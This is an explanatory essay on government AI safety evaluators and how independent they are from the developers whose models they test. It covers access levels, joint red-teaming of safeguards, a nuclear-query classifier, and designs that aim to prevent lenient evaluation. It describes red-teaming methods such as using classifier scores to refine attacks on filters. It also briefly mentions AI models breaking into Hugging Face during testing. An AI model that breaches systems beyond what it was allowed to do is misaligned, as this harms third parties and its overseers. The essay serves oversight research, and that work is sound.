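# Government technical experts working with AI developers, and the independence of their evaluations

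## What government AI evaluators do and what independence means

Government AI evaluators are technical experts employed by a state to test advanced AI models. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as competent help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards (refusals, filters, account bans) meant to prevent people from misusing those abilities. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also do a lot of this testing themselves.

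Governments began evaluating AI models in 2023. Until then, most tests of the strongest models happened inside AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British government gave this as a reason for founding its own institute. It added that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

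A government evaluator usually sees an unreleased model only because its developer has agreed to show it, which makes independence difficult. People disagree about how to respond. Some favour close partnership with the companies, some want more distance, and others would place evaluators inside the companies under rules that protect the evaluators.

### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It sits inside a government ministry, and a reorganisation seems to be under way. The web page for its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety by the Business,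 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, scrutinises a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In mid-2026 the institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding per financial year. Its funding will probably rise, since ministers promised an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

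Its American counterpart is much smaller. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, following an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At that point it had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

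The European AI Office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The European Commission created it in early 2024 within its own digital-policy department and planned that year for about 140 staff. That figure includes lawyers and economists, so it isn't comparable to the British count of technical staff.

Of the three, only the European office can compel developers to act, and it has been able to enforce its demands with fines since August 2026. UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' consent. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the UK institute access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when it and a company disagree about safety.

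### Evaluator, adviser, regulator

An evaluator measures something and reports the result. An adviser explains the result to someone with the power to act and recommends what to do about it. A regulator can give orders and punish those who disobey. One agency can do more than one of these jobs. The US road safety agency, which the Associated Press cites as a contrast with AI, both evaluates and regulates. It crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and then sets national standards.

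The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates and advises. Its founders said that it "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would bear no responsibility for release decisions. Part of the reason is that its staff judged the science too immature to support anything like a certificate, as they explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year.

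The institute advises both ministers and developers. In November 2026 it warned the Prime Minister in a letter that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute published the letter at the Prime Minister's request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers and says its close collaborations with them let it support their decisions about safety. The same staff therefore check a company's claims and help the company do better, and much of the later argument is about whether those two jobs are compatible.

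CAISI has the same two roles and no power to regulate. The European AI Office is a regulator that may also evaluate. In Britain, the MPs want a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit a release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises their plan. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would set the limits of acceptable risk, and the regulator would enforce them. At present, each developer applies its own safety thresholds and judges whether its systems meet them.

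### One model from agreement to release

No two engagements run alike, and what follows is a composite that leans on the British institute's account of its methods.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute that provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

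The evaluators then prepare well before they receive any particular model, because they will have little time once it arrives. They write the tests, have colleagues and outside advisers criticise them, and draft the outline of the final report, including the kinds of headline claim it might contain. They borrow the term "preregistration" for this. Some work, such as tuning the exact prompts, has to wait until they have the model.

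The developer gives evaluators access some time before launch. Each company and each exercise has a code name, and only people on a named list may know more. The version evaluators receive may not be the one released to the public. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough to stand in for the final one, but admits that nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

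Testing proceeds in tiers, at least in the institute's ideal version:

- The first tier is automatic. Software puts large sets of questions and tasks to the model and grades the answers, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It covers a lot of ground with low accuracy.
- If the results suggest a jump in some dangerous ability, people step in. They work out better ways to draw the ability out of the model, invent new attacks on its safeguards and read individual successes and failures closely. This adds a week or two.
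- Large jumps call for several weeks of work. Specialists carry out full red-teaming, meaning permitted attacks in search of weaknesses, and the institute may run a study in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

The evaluators report privately to the developer, before release if the schedule allows. Pre-deployment testing is useful because the developer can still change the model. For example, if a report describes an attack that gets past a filter, the developer can repair the filter. The company decides which repairs to make and whether to release the model.

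The institute may then publish a summary, or the developer may include one in the document it publishes alongside the model. The summary leaves out many details because a full account of how to extract weapons advice would itself be dangerous. The work continues after release. UK AISI considers new tools, such as web search, and new techniques that outsiders discover to be reasons to test an old model again, because either can give it new abilities.

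### Depth of access

How much evaluators learn depends on how much of the system they can see and change. For example, evaluators testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can learn more as the developer gives them more access.

| What the developer grants | What the evaluators can find out |
|---|---|
| The public product, as any customer has it | Whether dangerous requests meet a refusal |
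| The same product before release | The same, while the developer can still change it |
| A "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse, and a switch for the other safeguards | What the model can do when nothing holds it back |
| Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples that the evaluators choose | How much more a determined group could get out of it |
| Regular talks with the developer's engineers, and the results of its internal tests | Whether the outside tests missed an ability that the company has already seen |
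| Internal tools, staff and records | Whether the company really ran the tests and kept the safeguards that it describes |

Based on its experience, the AI Security Institute asks for everything in this table from the first row through the talks with engineers. The last row applies to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access like an employee's.

Shallow access does not simply make the answer vaguer. It tends to push it towards reassurance. If a model refuses a question, or if the evaluators have not found the prompt that brings out its best work, the result looks the same as inability. The institute concedes that even its own efforts have "a long way to go" before they approach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker could reach. (Errors the other way do happen, for instance when evaluators tune their prompts on the very tasks that they later score, but keeping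 the two sets of tasks apart mostly deals with that.)

### Five kinds of independence

Developers, ministers and evaluators do not always mean the same thing by "independent", so it helps to separate five meanings.

Staff are independent when neither their careers nor their finances depend on how they judge a model. Owning shares in the company would compromise that independence, and so would hoping for a job there. Past employment is a harder case. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jade Leung, whose appointment as vice-chair the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), once led OpenAI's governance team. Few other places teach the skills evaluators need. A past job does not by itself give someone a stake in the result, and the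 usual remedy applies to future jobs, through a cooling-off period during which people who leave an oversight post may not work for the firms they oversaw.

Independence of funding means that the developer does not pay for the test. UK AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they are more independent in this respect than a private evaluator paid by the developer. The separation is still not quite complete, because OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI may have done this out of public spirit, because it prefers CAISI to another evaluator, or for both reasons.

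Independence of access means that a developer cannot punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding by withholding the next model. Only a legal right to access fully secures this. Without one, an institute may have generous access for years but still know that it could end, and knowing this may affect its judgement even if no company ever threatens to withdraw access.

Independence of publication depends on who decides what a report says and whether it is published. A developer can reasonably ask evaluators to remove trade secrets, and a security agency can ask them to remove instructions for causing harm. Publication is independent if the evaluators make the final decision when they disagree with such a request.

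The fifth kind is independence from political direction. Ministers and officials may want a favourable verdict on a national champion, a harsh one on a company they dislike, or no published verdict at all. The British founding document promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", a narrower promise that an institute inside a ministry can more easily keep.

A body can have some of these and lack others, as CAISI did in mid-2026. Developers neither funded it nor shut it out. It went on testing models, and OpenAI and other companies spoke to administration officials about preserving its power. But officials in its own government, including the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

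### What the developer holds

Evaluators who test an AI model before its release need the developer to give them access, since the model runs on the developer's computers, whereas crash testers can buy a car from a dealer. The developer's engineers also know best how to get the model to perform well, which safeguards surround it and where earlier tests went wrong. A good evaluation needs both the access and this knowledge, so evaluators have reason to maintain a close relationship with the company.

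Even when acting in good faith, a company can grant access on terms that undermine the evaluation. Its launch date may leave evaluators only five days, enough for automated tests and little else. It may be too commercially cautious to share the helpful-only version of the model, which is trained to follow requests without refusing harmful ones. If the developer logs what the evaluators type, its staff can learn the questions, and a later model may do well on them without being any safer. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees against such logging, but it is still working out how much of its method it must reveal for a company to trust and act on a result. Giving the company a right to approve the published text would also undermine the evaluation.

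Evaluators who refuse a developer's poor terms may get no access to the model until it is on sale. If they accept, they may still find a problem, but they also risk giving a government's backing to a test that was unlikely to find one.

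## The case for close partnership with developers

UK AISI, CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all think government evaluators do their best work as partners of the companies whose models they test. The two companies set out their reasons on 12 September 2025, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI welcomed both accounts the same day in its own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Because all three posts come from the partners themselves, they are good sources for the case for partnership but less reliable on how well it works.

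The case for close partnership is that a serious test needs knowledge from both sides. A government knows things about weapons and attackers that a company has no safe way of learning, while the company knows things about its own system that outsiders could not work out in the few weeks before a launch. The two sides therefore have to talk, and keep talking as the system changes.

### What each side brings

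Nuclear weapon design is the clearest case of knowledge that only the state has. A company can guess which questions a bomb-maker would ask a chatbot, but it can't check the guess against real weapon designs. Anthropic says it doesn't assess nuclear risks alone because this information is sensitive. For other dangers, the state's advantage comes more from practice. Anthropic credits the government teams with experience in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, with what skills and by what route).

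Microsoft, which signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026, goes further in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, describing the necessary expertise as "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. That is almost literally true of nuclear weapons but probably too strong for cybersecurity, where many skilled attackers work for private firms. Anthropic draws on such outsiders through public bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. It finds that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws.

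Developers mainly contribute inside information. For example, an ordinary user trying to get past a classifier, an AI system that scores conversations for how harmful they look, learns only whether a request went through. Anthropic showed the government testers the scores as well, so when an attack failed they could still see whether a new wording had brought it closer to success. It also gave them design documents, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on forbidden requests, so they did not have to search blindly.

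Supporters expect governments to benefit too. UK AISI works with developers partly to inform governments about AI's risks. OpenAI says officials with hands-on experience of the newest models can write better informed guidance for the whole industry. If a government may have to legislate later, what it learns from this work could matter more than any single fix.

### Why a single test is not enough

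A test before launch measures only one version of a system. If evaluators report a hole in a filter and then leave, nobody outside the company knows whether the repair worked or opened another hole. Evaluators who keep working with the developer can attack the repaired filter to find out.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This continued through two product launches that summer, and the teams met about once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical periods. Both companies report that the joint red-teaming in 2025 exposed flaws, many of which they then fixed.

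Staying longer also gives evaluators time to learn the system. Anthropic accepts that single evaluations are useful and claims only that people who know a system well find complicated flaws that newcomers miss. This seems plausible, since finding an attack that combines several small weaknesses requires knowing about all of them. Learning a system this well takes a lot of staff time, though, and a body as small as CAISI can't meet every developer's engineers every week.

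Another reason Microsoft prefers long partnerships is that testing methods are unfinished. It wants to develop them with the government, including the datasets and procedures that make one test comparable with the next. A single visit before a launch would contribute little to this work.

### What the agreements provide

The main agreements that the two governments or their partners have made public cover the following.

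| Agreement | What the developer provides | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Research on how to measure abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before release, and access for assessment afterwards | "Targeted research"; with Microsoft, shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests |
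| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Not specified | Research on abilities and security risks |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possibly technical information, through a new sharing programme | Possibly safety research and work on safeguards |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to its most advanced models, and technical information | Research on safety, security and society's resilience |
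| UK with Microsoft, May 2026 | Its most advanced models, for testing | Methods for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards; research on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations |

In return, the American institute offered to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. When NIST announced the 2024 memoranda, it said the institute planned to do this in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST did not specify how long before release the institute would receive the models, which versions the companies would supply, or who would decide what to publish.

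CAISI later renegotiated both memoranda. NIST disclosed this in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and said the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI now has more or less access.

The same announcement introduced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST gave no separate terms for Google DeepMind or xAI,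 and most of the public information about Microsoft's agreement comes from Microsoft.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published three of its memoranda in full. They are short and contain little about testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one paragraph on the institute. The rest covers public services, supply chains, start-ups and access to Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even more tentative, listing each of the items in the table as something the expanded partnership with the institute "may include". It also covers data centres and the use of AI across government.

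The most specific of the three is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It runs for 36 months and promises the institute priority access, but does not define "priority". Google DeepMind had been working with the institute since the institute was founded, mainly on testing. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say the company planned to add access to its proprietary data and ideas as well as its models, along with joint publications and technical discussions between the two teams. The shared research would cover ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning, the effects of chatbots on people's wellbeing, and simulations of how AI might change the labour market.

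This memorandum also has a clause on conflicts of interest. The two sides planned to explore a version of Google's Gemini model for government departments, so the ministry whose staff test Google's models might also buy them. The clause therefore states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for future government contracts.

All three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None of them sets a minimum time for testing, commits either side to a set number of staff, requires the developer to fix problems the institute finds, or specifies who has final approval of published reports. Each memorandum allows for separate binding agreements, so the parties may have agreed to some of these terms elsewhere. But the public texts don't show whether the institute has editorial control.

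Supporters can fairly reply that loose terms are useful in a field that changes this quickly. NIST says that CAISI's agreements are flexible enough to respond to new advances, and this flexibility has helped at least once. In July 2025, CAISI and OpenAI extended their work to the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for a user. OpenAI released it almost a year after signing its memorandum, so a detailed contract from 2024 might well have left it out.

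### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

The best example of the argument from shared expertise comes from outside the two institutes. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop the spread of such weapons. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons, and it later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed to be a first for a model of this kind.

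After a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA started to build a defence. Anthropic wanted a classifier that would spot conversations about developing nuclear weapons without flagging the far more common ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff knew how to build classifiers but didn't know which details of a conversation should worry them. The NNSA did know, and much of that knowledge was secret.

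It solved this by writing a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email. Its engineers never had to see the secrets behind the list.

Anthropic also had limits on what it could share for testing. It has to protect its users' data, so it could not simply pass their chats to a nuclear weapons agency. Instead, it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial conversations, some harmful and some innocent, which numbered more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

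In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless prompts. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic published these figures itself and called the testing preliminary.

The results are good, but they are weaker evidence about how the classifier treats innocent users than they seem. If misses were the only errors, and errors came to 3.8% of all prompts, then roughly 73% of the prompts must have been weapons queries. That leaves about 80 innocent prompts out of a little over 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent prompt in fifty would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

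This matters because real conversations are very different from the test set. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand came from somebody trying to build a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every real catch. (Both numbers are made up for illustration, and the true rates could be much better.) The detection rate also calls for some caution, because Anthropic says that the artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges, and a competent bomb-maker would presumably try to hide their purpose.

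Anthropic was already running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic when it announced the tool in August 2025. The classifier raised false alarms during a period of news about the Middle East, when it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless because it had more context. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in real use, but gave no error rates for real traffic.

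Some experts doubt that the classifier offers much protection. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier to protect.

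She has a point about secrets, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier is useful. A model might help a weapons project by explaining and organising public knowledge, and a company may want to know that someone is attempting such a project even if the model could tell that person little. The strongest reply would be evidence from the NNSA's year of red-teaming, because the agency could judge whether Claude's answers were dangerous. Anthropic did not disclose what the red-teamers found, perhaps because it couldn't. The public therefore has to take the need for the classifier largely on trust, a recurring drawback of partnerships that rely on secret knowledge.

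Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the arrangement and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum later studied a related problem, the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. Its *Research Update* (2026) says that AI may accelerate existing threats to such sites rather than create entirely new ones. It also says that it is uncertain which safeguards developers should build, partly because nuclear information is so sensitive. This partly supports Anthropic's view that companies need the state's help here, but it doesn't show that any other developer adopted the classifier.

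In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to compromise on how the military could use it (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The following week an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so a break with NNSA would probably not switch it off. But Anthropic would lose the people best able to tell it when the list of warning signs was out of date.

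### Can a voluntary partner be strict?

One objection to close partnership is that evaluators who could lose access to a developer's next model may soften a critical report, or test less thoroughly in the first place.

The companies reply that government testers have good reasons to be tough. OpenAI describes them as organisations with "both the resources and incentives to rigorously evaluate AI systems". It doesn't say what the incentives are, but the state pays the testers' salaries and would have to deal with the damage if criminals or a hostile country exploited a flaw they had missed. The companies also point out that in 2025 government testers broke through Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and that both companies described the flaws in public.

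Supporters could add that developers gain from strict testing, since a lenient red team is little help to a company that wants to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Developers' openness may even depend on evaluators having no power to penalize them. Anthropic gave government testers a record of its known weaknesses, and it might have been slower to do so if those testers could have fined it for them.

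I would expect this reply to hold for flaws that a company can repair quickly, because there both sides want the same thing.

The case for close partnership is less convincing where acting on a finding would be expensive for the developer, such as a conclusion that a model needs another three months of work before release. Neither company's account from September 2025 includes a finding that delayed a launch. Perhaps none arose, but the evidence that evaluators are strict comes from cases where strictness cost the developer fairly little.

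UK AISI's defenders can answer that delaying launches was never its job, and that a government that wants that power should give it to a regulator, as the British MPs propose. Evaluators would then not have to enforce anything, but the regulator would still rely on their judgement of systems they had helped to repair, and on access that the developer could withdraw.

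## The case for keeping evaluators at arm's length

Supporters of keeping evaluators at a distance point to the developer's power to withdraw access. A developer decides whether outsiders can test its model, which ones, and when. Evaluators who hope to test the next model therefore have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. The public can't tell a softened report from a report on a safe model, so the developer gains trust that the test did not justify. A government that accepts this argument will secure its evaluators' independence before it negotiates for access.

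### How a mild test earns trust

Developers do have most of the control that the argument assumes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) had already described evaluations as voluntary and found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got limited access. In September 2026 six companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no uniform rules to rely on when they deal with much more powerful companies.

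The usual reason to expect lenient evaluations is commercial. Kalkar and colleagues, quoting the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), write that when a company can choose who tests its model, evaluators have an incentive to show the model in a "favorable light rather than the most accurate" one to win repeat business. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, also sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they test, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

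Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top grade. Investors relied on the grades, which hid the risk in many bundles of mortgages, until the housing market collapsed.

Developers can distort results by choosing among evaluators, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators score the same model, their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on the true score, and the developer publishes only the most favourable result. On average, that result will be about 0.85 standard deviations too favourable. Similarly, if companies keep rehiring the evaluators who happen to see less danger, evaluations as a whole will become more lenient over time, even if no evaluator's judgement changes.

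Readers could notice this only if they knew how hard the evaluators had looked. OpenAI itself recommends that reports state which claim a test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. A summary without either gives readers only the verdict.

They also may not know what is missing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly too strong for OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected a break-in by OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. The break-in might therefore have become public anyway, though perhaps not OpenAI's role in it.

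Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that a strict test finds 80% of these flaws while a mild test reports only 30%. A clean result from the strict test lowers the chance that the model is flawed from 20% to about 5%, but a clean result from the mild test lowers it only to about 15%. Readers who mistake the mild test for the strict one therefore underestimate the chance of a flaw by a factor of about three.

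By the same numbers, though, the mild test still found three flaws in ten, and the developer could repair them. The harm came from readers overrating the test, and a frank account of its limits would prevent much of that. Supporters of arm's-length evaluation answer that evaluators who depend on the developer are in a weak position to insist on such an account.

Trust in an evaluation can also have legal value, even when the evaluation hasn't earned it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's pilot programme, enacted in May 2026, lets companies that pass verification obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases. A draft federal bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI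 companies more than people.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI evaluators actually soften their findings. Kalkar and colleagues infer this from incentives and from precedents such as the rating agencies, though an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also supports it. The rating agencies may also be an imperfect comparison. Many investors would not buy a security without a good rating, whereas a developer can usually release a model with no outside report, so it has less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. That will change where audits become compulsory, as they will for large developers in Illinois from 2028. A law that requires an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor could make the problem worse.

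### Letting developers pay but not choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund. An administrator would pick an evaluator for each job from a list of qualified organisations, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. Evaluators would be paid when they reached agreed milestones, such as handing over their evidence, and would not earn more for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose its own.

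A separate oversight body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, inspect samples of their work and remove those who fall short. The developer could dispute findings but not suppress them. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. The public would still have to trust someone, but it would be someone with no commercial reason to please the developer.

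Much of this design comes from finance and medicine. Listed American companies must pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies help pay for the government's review of their trials. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded by an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, but it still relies on Meta to keep adding money.

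The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, use industry fees to fund them and help new firms enter the market, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, want government to oversee private auditors partly because they expect government's own technical judgement to become less independent. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

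Other critics of the present system favour different remedies. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market of licensed verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers in such a market could still pick their own auditors, and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance.

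| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Who chooses who assesses the risk? | Main safeguard against mildness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar and colleagues | Yes, for high-risk uses | The fund's administrator | The developer pays but can't choose or suppress |
| Federation of American Scientists | No, the fee is opt-in | The clearinghouse | Accreditation and neutral assignment |
| Fathom | No | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Government sets the standards |
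| Institute for Law & AI | Yes, they must have insurance | The developer, by choosing an insurer | An insurer that is too mild loses its own money |

The main disagreement is over whether evaluations should be compulsory. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary scheme, so the scheme would mostly examine companies with less to fear. Supporters of a voluntary scheme can reply that it could start sooner than a compulsory one, and that customers might come to distrust companies that stay out.

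Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators with no stake in the result, while the Institute for Law & AI's insurance proposal would give insurers a large stake in getting it right. Insurance should work well for ordinary, frequent losses, but probably less well for a catastrophe larger than the insurer's capital, because the insurer could not pay for most of the damage. Government evaluators worry mainly about such catastrophes.

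### When the state pays the evaluators

The commercial argument mostly doesn't apply to government evaluators, because they don't lose income when a developer chooses another evaluator. But they still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a neutral clearinghouse would not change that.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one whose evaluators can judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and to keep working over time, and an evaluator with no customers to satisfy could fail both conditions.

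A study of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa found that teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computers or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. Only the two teams that controlled both the design and the resources reached a high level. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the study's definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, as its authors acknowledge.

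Ten government institutes took part in at least one of three joint tests that an international network of AI safety institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the last test, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran them. There is no record that Canada's institute ran models in any of the three tests either, so national wealth doesn't explain which institutes ran them. Automated scoring in the last test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff who knew Kiswahili had not set the scoring rules.

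So a state's own institute can still lack control over its evaluations. However, Canada and Kenya may have agreed to specialise, and the published reports may omit some of what they did.

Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw it at will. They did not assess UK AISI's private tests of unreleased models, but by that rule UK AISI doesn't fully control those evaluations, even if it owns the computers, because the developer can withdraw the model. They also draw on work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access, even if nobody censors them.

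This pressure could be worse for a government institute than for a private firm. A firm that loses one client can look for others, including the many businesses that use AI but don't develop it. UK AISI exists to test the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make. But a government, unlike a private evaluator, can respond to a refusal with legislation. A company that expects this has a reason to keep giving evaluators access even after a harsh report, so the pressure on evaluators depends partly on how seriously companies take the threat of legislation.

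### Scale AI and the return of commercial ties

Public funding protects the independence of evaluations only while publicly funded staff do the work. In February 2025, Scale AI announced that the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) had chosen it as the first outside company authorised to assess models. Scale and the institute were to develop the tests together. Developers could volunteer to have Scale run the tests, then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. The American institute is small, so it has an obvious reason to want extra staff and equipment.

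Scale AI, which had government authority to assess models, made much of its money by preparing training data for AI developers, so it might be evaluating its own customers' models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. The deal does not show that Scale favoured anyone, but it gave Meta's rivals a new reason not to show Scale their unreleased models. It would also have given the public a reason to doubt a positive evaluation of Meta's models.

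Neither Scale nor CAISI seems to have published any results from the arrangement or announced that it was over, so it is unclear what became of it.

The clearinghouse would face the same risk, since it would also rely on private firms. Accrediting Scale once, in February, would not have addressed a sale in June. Kalkar and colleagues propose periodic reviews of evaluators' conflicts of interest, and a bill in Ohio would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence. Either rule would probably have forced a decision about Scale.

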